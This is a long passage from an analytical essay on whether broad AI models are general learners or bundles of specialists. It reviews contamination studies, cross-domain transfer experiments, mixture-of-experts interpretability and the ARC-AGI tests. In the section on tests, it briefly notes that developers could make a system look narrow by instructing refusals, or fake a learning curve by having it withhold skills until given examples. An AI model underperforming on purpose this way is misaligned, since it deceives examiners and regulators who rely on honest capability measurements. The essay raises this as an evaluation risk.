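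They compare intelligence to the inverse square law, a simple relation that describes gravity, electrostatic force and the fading of sound with distance. Someone who understands the law in one field can adapt it to others with little extra work. "Vast assemblages of diverse calculators" do not meet this standard, because each added specialist provides only one more ability.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail the same test. The best-known evidence concerns a puzzle about a stomach tumour. Strong radiation would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story before trying the puzzle, in which a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers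 along different roads. In one experiment, where the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people solved the puzzle without a hint, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. When people were told to use the story, everyone solved the puzzle in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

Experts are often no more flexible. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices in adapting to arbitrary changes in the rules, and expert accountants had more trouble applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Experts look versatile, Kilov argues, mainly because they have met so many variations that few cases are really new to them. Kilov accepts that scientists sometimes do carry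 a deep principle from one field to another, but suggests that a run of such successes may be partly luck. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, some will get fifteen or more heads without any special skill. (Kilov puts the number at about ten, but it should be about 200, which makes the point stronger.)

Kilov concludes that if we call such people intelligent, we should say the same of "an archipelago of experts", an AI system made up of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

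The evidence shows that human skills are often narrow, but that isn't enough to support Kilov's conclusion. Only three of fifteen people succeeded, and with so small a sample the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 48%. More importantly, most people could use the story once they were told it was relevant, so their difficulty was in noticing the connection. The same hint would not help a fixed bundle of narrow systems that lacked a suitable specialist.

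The studies of experts also test people after they have trained. A neurologist who struggles with heart cases once knew no neurology, and could probably have trained as a cardiologist instead. Kilov says that people who apply ideas across domains usually do so by building up knowledge of each new domain. This learning may be slow and inelegant, but a fixed archipelago cannot do it, so Kilov's comparison works much better for an archipelago that can add islands.

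Kilov's evidence counts against concluding that a system is a bundle rather than a general learner just because its skills are separate and do not help one another. By that reasoning, many human experts would not be general learners either.

### Objections to Drexler, and the arrival of broad single models

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But Ngo expected unified systems to outcompete services eventually, because many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and could not see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share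 that work. Designers could let the parts of a system develop whatever roles and connections worked best, but then the parts would no longer be services with known tasks. If such parts still counted as services, Ngo pointed out, we could also call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Ngo also argued that separate services would be inefficient. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services need similar faculties, it is wasteful to build them again for each one. A system that could pick up new tasks quickly would also avoid repeated training. Ngo thought that a system with both shared faculties and quick learning would simply be an AGI of the usual kind. The objection applies to step 3 of Drexler's scheme, because a training service that keeps getting better at building specialists from little data may end up doing most tasks itself.

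Finally, Ngo doubted that the orchestrator could stay narrow, because combining services to carry out arbitrary new tasks would take broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the orchestrator could itself be made of limited services, and thought the real disagreement was over how well such a divided system could compete.

Shah made a related prediction from the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems assembled from hand-designed parts. Shah therefore expected a single general system to outperform specialised services at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah expected the services to come first because they need less computing power.

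Drexler wrote in a 2019 report that it was "difficult to imagine" what generalisation by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper about a month later, and within a few years single language models were translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. Looking back on the report in 2023, Drexler acknowledged having expected separate systems for these tasks. Drexler also conceded that the new models significantly weakened, but did not refute, the argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Drexler still thought the services model described practice well, because companies were adapting general models to particular jobs. Drexler also saw no persuasive case that powerful single agents would be more valuable or safer.

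Both sides were partly right. Single models became far broader than Drexler had expected, which favours Ngo and Shah. But developers also build bundles from these models by connecting them to tools and to other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues note that some AI agents are already elaborate multi-agent systems.

Bundles are harder to recognise when their specialists are made from a general model, because each specialist may keep some of the model's other abilities. In the customer-support study, a specialist in listing the tasks agreed at a meeting still scored 57.1 on summarising meetings, compared with about 67 for the summarising specialists. But a specialist in labelling the outcomes of calls scored below 5 on every task that required writing text. An examiner who knows only that a system is a specialist therefore knows very little about what else it can do.

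A company could go further and offer ten specialists that are all the same model with ten different sets of instructions. The router would choose a set of instructions, and the "translator" and the "chemist" would have identical weights. If the underlying model could learn the dance notation from a hundred examples, any of the ten might learn it too, unless it was instructed to refuse. A diagram of this product would show a bundle, but the product's response to a new task would depend mostly on what the one model had learned in training.

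## How far broad training data explains one model's breadth

Training data could explain in several ways why a single model passes tests in ten domains. The data may have included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. It may instead have included many similar tasks from each domain, so that the model learned ten skills more or less separately, which we call coverage in this section. Or the model may have learned abilities in some domains that also help in others, which is transfer.

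These explanations predict different results on tests the model has not met:

| Source of the breadth | New questions of the same type | A different test in the same domain | A domain left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Coverage | Passes | Passes if the training data had similar tasks | Fails |
| Transfer | Passes | Passes | Does better because of training elsewhere |

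Several explanations for breadth can be true of one model. It might have been trained on the questions in the law test and on thousands of tasks like those in the accounting test, and have done well in chemistry because of what it learned from mathematics. Correlations between domain scores do not help much in telling these explanations apart because, as Krakauer points out, language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and the shared data could produce the correlations without any shared mechanism.

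### Test questions in the training data

Developers usually search their training data for copies of test questions and delete them. Most searches compare wording, so they miss the same question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item from which a model can learn enough to solve the test item. They looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data.

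Researchers found at least one duplicate in Olmo's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. No standard removal method would have caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The data also contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in a logic test called ZebraLogic, a mistake that the Olmo team has since fixed.

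Spiesberger and colleagues then measured what duplicates do to scores. They split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related test. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test and training material | Before | Trained half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact copies | 46 | 63 | 49 | 55 before, 49 after |
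| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46 | 55 | 54 | 55 before, 67 after |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 37 | 48 | 43 | 50 before, 50 after |
| MuSR, exact copies | 66 | 88 | 87 | 28 before, 28 after |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66 | 86 | 86 | 28 before, 29 after |

Training on exact copies of MBPP questions improved scores mainly on those questions, as expected from contamination. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, Olmo 3 improved just as much on questions it had not trained on as on the others. The model had learned how to handle that type of question, but its score on a related test of detective stories did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

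The flat result on the detective stories is weak evidence against wider learning. Random guessing would score about 24% on that test and Olmo 3 scored 28%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The related test for MBPP was also about programming, and Olmo 3 could do more than half of it. Semantic duplicates raised the score there by 12 points, which looks like real learning about programming.

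The effect also appeared at a realistic dose. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, and then trained new copies with 500 of those examples replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR questions. The copies scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions. (For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model with clean data got worse late in training.)

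An examiner who keeps the questions secret but publishes samples therefore guards against only one of these problems. Secret questions would have exposed the model that trained on exact copies of MBPP, but not the models that trained on MuSR.

### Practice on the tested kind of task

Developers can also raise scores without duplicates of test questions in the training data, by training models more on the kinds of tasks that tests use. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared models from before and after November 2023. For the same computing power, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on the exam questions in MMLU and 19 points higher on the word problems in GSM8K. When the researchers trained all 56 models on the same large set of practice questions, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

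On two other tests, of school science and common sense, the newer models had no advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice exams. A domain count with a pass mark between the old scores and the new ones would have recorded this improvement as greater breadth.

An older study of image models gives an idea of how much data coverage takes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "abbey", appeared in the models' training data. Average performance on a concept followed roughly

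$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of training examples with that concept and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, the next five points take 10,000. The pattern remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million. On this account, a model looks broad because its data are broad, and it should be weak wherever they are thin. But the study only compared concepts within each model. It did not test whether learning about some concepts makes others easier to learn.

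### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training copies of one model on different domains and testing each copy on all of those domains. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They built a dataset of 92,000 problems called Guru, drew 3,000 from each domain, and trained separate copies of the language model Qwen2.5 on each set. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains, while performance in logic,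 simulation and tables improved little unless the training included problems from the same domain.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 improved in mathematics, code and science after training in other domains because its pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, had already included a great deal of all three. Difficulty also mattered, since training elsewhere improved results on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard competition problems in the same two domains.

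The Guru model with 7 billion parameters, which was trained on the whole dataset, scored 39.4 on a type of logic puzzle. Three models that other teams had built from the same base, mainly with mathematics and science problems, scored 1.0 or less. Yet one of those three, which had trained on mathematics, beat the Guru model 69 to 62 on a simulation test, so even the domains that seemed to need their own data did not always need it.

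Cheng and colleagues also used two tests from outside the six domains. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model was about average among the four models on both, so training on six domains did not clearly help outside them. The 32-billion-parameter version did somewhat better, scoring 34 on one of the tests, compared with 28 and 29 for two other models.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same six domains with smaller models and only 1,000 problems per domain, and found more transfer to simulation. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful domains to learn from, although developers rely on it more than any other for this kind of training. Transfer therefore depends on both domains and on the model, so a list of domains that need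 their own data may not hold for the next model.

Yang and colleagues also estimate transfer while training is under way. The gradient $g_i$ for domain $i$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would increase its error there fastest, so training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. The effect of that step on the error $L_j$ in another domain is approximately

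$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice in one domain reduces errors in the other. If they are at right angles, practice has no effect on the other domain, and if they point in opposite directions, it increases errors there. In a bundle of separate programs, no two specialists share a weight, so the dot product of the gradients is exactly zero for every pair of domains. This would clearly distinguish a bundle from a single model that shares its learning across domains, but an examiner would need access to the weights. The alignment between domains in this study was also small in absolute terms, so the method uses only the ranking.

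### Learning something new or using what was already there

When training in one domain improves a model's performance in another, the skill may have transferred, or the model may already have had the ability and only learned to use it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give the best reason to take the second explanation seriously. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a second AI model rated its replies without being shown correct answers.

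On a test of competition mathematics, the original model scored 71.6%, the copy with mathematical practice 79.8%, and the copy with chat practice 79.2%. On a programming test, the original scored 58.5% and both copies scored between 82% and 83%. On the hardest competition problems, the copy with mathematical practice did only slightly better than the copy with chat practice, scoring 14.3% compared with 11.7%.

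Most of the chat copy's mathematical ability probably came from pretraining. The chat requests covered many subjects and may have included some mathematics, but they are very unlikely to have taught it. Reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 27% to 20%, and badly formatted answers had been rare from the start, so better formatting can't explain all of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues cite even stranger results, in which mathematics scores rose after training that rewarded answers at random.

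Training on other subjects, by contrast, produced only part of a model's skill at conversation. On a test in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of another model, training on mathematics raised the score from 4 to 30, while training on chat raised it to 61. A model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, also reached only 30. The rest of the improvement required training on open-ended requests with a reward for good replies.

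The method of training can matter as much as the domain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. They used reinforcement learning for one copy and had another imitate worked solutions from a stronger model:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
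| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies are almost equally good at mathematics, but the one that learned by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A high mathematics score can therefore accompany either wide benefits or serious damage to other abilities. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 models that other teams released.

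The huge gain in planning should not count for much as evidence of transfer. A model that jumps from 11% to between 65% and 69% after either kind of mathematical training could probably do much of the planning already and had trouble answering in the required form. Planning accounts for about two thirds of the average gain from reinforcement learning on four non-mathematical reasoning tests, which rose from 30 to 51. (The paper prints 60, which does not match the four scores.)

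Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because it changes the model's internal activity less. Their measurements support this for mathematics, where activity shifted by 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. On conversation and similar tasks, the shifts were nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2), but the average scores were 53 after reinforcement learning and 21 after imitation. Something other than the size of the shift must explain the difference in scores.

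All of these experiments started from models whose pretraining data already included some material from every tested domain. They can show what a little extra training does, but they cannot separate the effects of coverage and transfer during pretraining, when a model acquires most of its breadth. Researchers would have to exclude a domain from the start of pretraining to separate the two.

### A narrow skill that needed broad training

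*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a very small artificial problem. A network receives a string of zeros and ones and must classify whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple tasks each use a different set of four positions, and one composite task uses all sixteen. A few extra digits at the start of the string specify the task.

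Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four simple tasks and a composite of them. Each simple task was to tell whether a group of four positions held an odd or even number of 1s, and the composite task was to do the same for all sixteen positions. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite task, but none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did, even after two billion examples. The networks trained on all five tasks could probably work out the answer for each group and then combine the four results, which is much easier than learning about sixteen positions at once. A network that never sees the simple tasks has no easy way to find those intermediate steps.

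This is transfer in the strict sense, because practice on the simple tasks caused the success on the composite one. So a developer who wanted only the narrow skill would have had to train a broader network to get it. Michaud and colleagues suggest this may be part of why the best systems in many narrow fields are general models. They also warn that their problem is contrived, and that developers can train a self-driving car without teaching it to read books. No one yet knows how often real domains depend on one another this way.

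### Whether one network can be a bundle inside

Even if a model has one set of weights, it might do its work in separate compartments, one for law and another for chemistry. Many large language models have a design that seems to invite this. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, along with a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$, the output is

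$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Only a small part of the model runs for each token, which saves computing power. The design only partly resembles a bundle with a router. A bundle's router sends a whole request to one specialist, while this model selects experts again for every token in each layer that contains them. The experts also train together and share the rest of the network.

A typical expert handles a loose collection of small, mostly unrelated topics rather than one subject. For each expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 text features that best predicted when the model would use it, then sorted the features for all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. They fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 if features were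 assigned at random.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert may handle unrelated topics. Such topics rarely come up together, so the expert has less trouble keeping them apart. Developers also usually penalise a model for using some experts far more than others. When a batch of text covers only a few subjects, spreading it evenly over all the experts forces the model to split each subject among several of them.

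Differences between subjects are clearer at the level of individual neurons, the smallest units in a network. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of six models on texts from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. They counted the top 6.25% in each layer as important. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their important neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance. The important neurons for one domain were spread over several experts, which also held important neurons for other domains.

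This looks somewhat like a bundle, but some of the apparent division by domain could be a division by type of exercise. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between formats, with multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same subject sharing only about 35% of their important neurons. The domains also overlapped, since only 28 to 40% of a domain's important neurons were important for that domain alone.

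Developers can also make the experts divide by subject. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) adds a training objective that encourages experts to diverge. Many experts in its models then handled mostly one domain, whereas those trained without the objective handled a fairly even mix. Experts that specialize by subject may therefore reflect a choice about training rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

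Even a single skill in a network can be made up of many small parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models did simple sums and found no single procedure like the one children learn at school. Instead, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and raise the likelihood of answers that fit it. For 91 + 67, one neuron might boost answers between 150 and 180 and another might boost answers that end in 8. With enough of these rules combined, the model outputs 158. Together, the rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

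A model like this can answer sums it has never seen, so it has done more than memorise. But its rules work for numbers like those in its training data and could fail on much longer numbers, where the school procedure would still work. The models were small by current standards, and simple sums may be a poor guide to how a model works through a long problem in steps.

If a broad model were a collection of separate parts, developers should be able to keep the parts for one skill and remove the rest. Michaud and colleagues tried this in small networks that had learned two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks. They removed as many neurons as they could while preserving a network's ability on one family. Often the network also kept some of its ability on the other family, because the two relied on some of the same neurons. They then tried to cut a language model with about a billion parameters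 down to one that only handled Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python.

This seems to conflict with the separate sets of neurons in the mixture-of-experts models. The retraining may explain it, since a model can rebuild a skill in whatever neurons remain, and the Python model also had a different design. In the small networks, a penalty during further training was enough to gather one family into fewer neurons and erase the other. The same skill can therefore be hard or easy to separate from others, depending on how developers trained the network.

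Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's breadth comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from one unified algorithm. In the first case, developers should in principle be able to extract strong narrow systems from the model, while in the second, a narrow system as strong as the general one may be hard to build. Their results do not settle which is closer to the truth, and a model could contain both.

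### What new mathematics adds

The strongest evidence against explaining models by their training data comes from their work on previously unsolved problems. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

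Contamination cannot explain this result, because nobody had a proof that could have been in the training data. The simplest form of coverage, where a model adapts the solution of a nearly identical problem, cannot explain it either, because specialists would probably have noticed such a solution in 35 years of searching. The models must have combined known ideas in a new way, which is also how human mathematicians produce most of their proofs. The result even meets Chollet's stricter standard of generalisation, because the developers had not seen the solution either.

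The proof is still a result within mathematics, where training data are plentiful and a computer can often check the answers. It does not show that learning mathematics made the models better at law or nursing. A bundle with an equally good mathematical specialist could have produced the same proof without any improvement in its legal specialist. The proof also leaves the domain count unchanged, because mathematics was already counted as a pass.

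The training experiments on small models suggest that practice in one domain helps less in more distant ones. Mathematical practice improved programming about as much as any other practice did, but it gave only part of the improvement in conversation that chat practice gave. The same may not hold for the models that now prove open conjectures. Their developers could find out by training two copies of a model, one with advanced mathematics and one without, and comparing them in a distant field. An outside examiner, who has no such pair, could instead test the model in a domain that its training left out, but would first have to find out which domain that was.

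## Tests that separate a learner from a bundle

An examiner who doesn't know what a model was trained on can invent a domain that nobody could have trained it on. This and several other tests give information about the type of system that a domain count doesn't. All of them can mislead in either direction, because developers have different reasons to cheat. A developer selling a system wants it to pass, while one trying to stay below a breadth threshold may want it to look narrow. Making it look narrow is easier, because the developer only has to instruct the model to refuse anything outside ten listed fields. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a system can't learn, unless the examiner can test the underlying model without such instructions.

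### Domains kept secret until the test

The examiner creates a domain after the developers have finished their systems, gives each system a small set of examples, and tests it once. The dance notation is one such domain. A single test can expose a fixed bundle, but the examiner needs many tests to distinguish a learner from a broadly trained model, and a short time limit to distinguish a learner from an extensible bundle.

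The secret domains also have to differ from one another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the newest ARC test, describes how the foundation's designers check this. If a single program could solve two of their games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too alike. For example, if two games each take 1,000 lines of code to solve, but one 900-line program can solve both, then passing the second game adds little to passing the first.

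Test questions become harder to keep secret the more they are used, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's own servers. The foundation keeps 55 games for testing commercial models and accepts a small risk that they will leak. It keeps another 55 for contest entries, which run offline. A regulator could also test any system offline, but only if the company handed over the model.

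A developer who knows the format of a secret test can generate thousands of similar tasks and train on them. If the system has a week and a network connection, the developer's engineers could also build a specialist system by hand and add it before the deadline. Unless the examiner cuts the connection, the test covers the engineers as well as the system.

### Learning curves at equal cost

A learning curve shows how a system's score changes with experience. The examiner tests the system with no examples, then with 10, 30 and 100, using new questions each time. Two systems that both finish at 80% may have started at 5% and 70%, and only the first has clearly learned much during the test. A general learner's score should start low and rise early. A fixed bundle's score should stay low, and so should an extensible bundle's until it has the time and data to train a specialist, when it should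 jump. A broadly trained model should start with a high score in a domain close to its training data and gain little from the examples.

The comparison is fair only if every system gets the same examples, time and money. Equal cost is hard to define when some of the learners are people. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, 27 times as much. ARC Prize also made an estimate that counted only the electricity a player's brain uses, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that standard, Astra costs about 500,000 times as much. Two AI systems are easier to compare because the examiner can give both the same budget.

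A curve can rise without much learning, because a model already trained on ten dance notations may use the examples only to identify which of them the new one resembles. To check, the examiner can write a second version of the new notation in which the same signs have different meanings. A system that learns from the examples should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on a stored notation should do badly on at least one. A developer could also fake a steep curve by making the system withhold a skill until it is given examples.

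Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research should aim for the speed of such learning instead of general intelligence. Their goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important human task and could also do useful tasks that people cannot. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks has less for each one.

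Hassabis had already answered an earlier version of this argument. According to The Decoder, he said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns from. A Forbes column that Machine Learning Times republished described the proposal as a welcome replacement for a "hazy, overzealous goal".

Neither response addresses the practical difficulty that speed depends on where a system starts. A bundle that already has a suitable specialist needs no time to adapt. Speed can also be measured in more than one way, such as by time or number of examples. One system might learn the notation in two minutes from 10,000 examples and another in an hour from 20, so the examiner has to fix all but one quantity and measure the last. Even then, a bundle that can be extended quickly would score as well as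 a single model. That suits Goldfeder and colleagues, who want adaptable specialists, but a regulator who treats bundles and single models differently would need another test.

### The ARC tests

The ARC series is the longest-running attempt to measure learning instead of skill. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was released in 2019 and consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

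The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, as Chollet pointed out in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 87.5% in an expensive configuration.

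ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the hidden puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so a system has to work out for itself what it could have seen in the earlier puzzles. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and later levels combine mechanics introduced separately in earlier ones.

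The score depends on how few moves a system needs. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of moves the system made, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game a system that completes only the first three cannot score above 40%. Counting moves penalises systems that try everything, but thinking between moves does not lower the score.

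A typical person may not be able to solve every game, even though the foundation says that people can solve 100% of them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

At launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By autumn some models had reached almost 100%, as these figures from ARC Prize's *Results* show:

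| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
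| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores near 100% come from runs with software that preserves a model's reasoning between moves. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which reverses their order.

Astra also learned efficiently by the test's measure. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

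### Better learning or training for the format

The rise in scores on the first two ARC tests is probably due in part to training aimed at the format. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models the puzzles as grids of digits, without saying which colour each digit stands for. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material. A developer can also ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles will then resemble something in the training data, even if nobody has leaked them.

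Very small programs can also do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports that a network with about 7 million parameters scored roughly 45%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and getting almost the same score on the public puzzles. These programs learn new rules from a few examples, but only rules about coloured grids. Adding one to a fixed bundle of ten specialists would not make the bundle any better at learning a dance notation or a new tax law.

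ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its hidden games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones. Scores on the public games mean very little, because the foundation has published a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% was on the public games.

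Better software explains part of the rise on the hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved, with no change to the model, when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. But the best score with the standard software rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by December, so most of the improvement came from the models.

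Hand-built strategies do not seem to be the main reason either. Researchers at Duke University wrote software around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to ARC Prize, the mid-2026 contest winners at Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and credited better base models and the ability to process images.

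Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, and the scores cannot rule this out. Such practice would help a model choose which kinds of rule to try first, or in Chollet's terms, raise its priors, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game by playing it. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the programs it wrote showed some of its learning. In a maze game, it started with a program for navigation, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen.

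Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Some of that gap may come from the software around the models, but it is large enough to suggest that skill at ARC puzzles is weak evidence of an ability to learn in a new format. The same could be true of skill at ARC games. An examiner could find out by writing games that have hidden rules and use sounds or typed commands instead of grids, trying them on people first, and testing a model before the format is public. A score close to the model's score on grid games would be good evidence of general learning, while a drop to 10% would suggest that its grid score came from practice with grids.

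Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable interpretation is that the best models learn unfamiliar grid games in fewer moves than most people, though how much their training helped is unknown. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

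### Close variants of familiar questions

An easier test to run is to change the names, numbers or layout of a well-known question and ask it again. A model that has memorised the answer should do worse on the variant. A learner should do about as well as before, and so should a bundle of competent specialists. The test can therefore reveal memorised answers, but it cannot distinguish a good bundle from a learner. Developers can defeat it by generating variants in bulk and training on them.

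*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses variants of the same question to measure reliability. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

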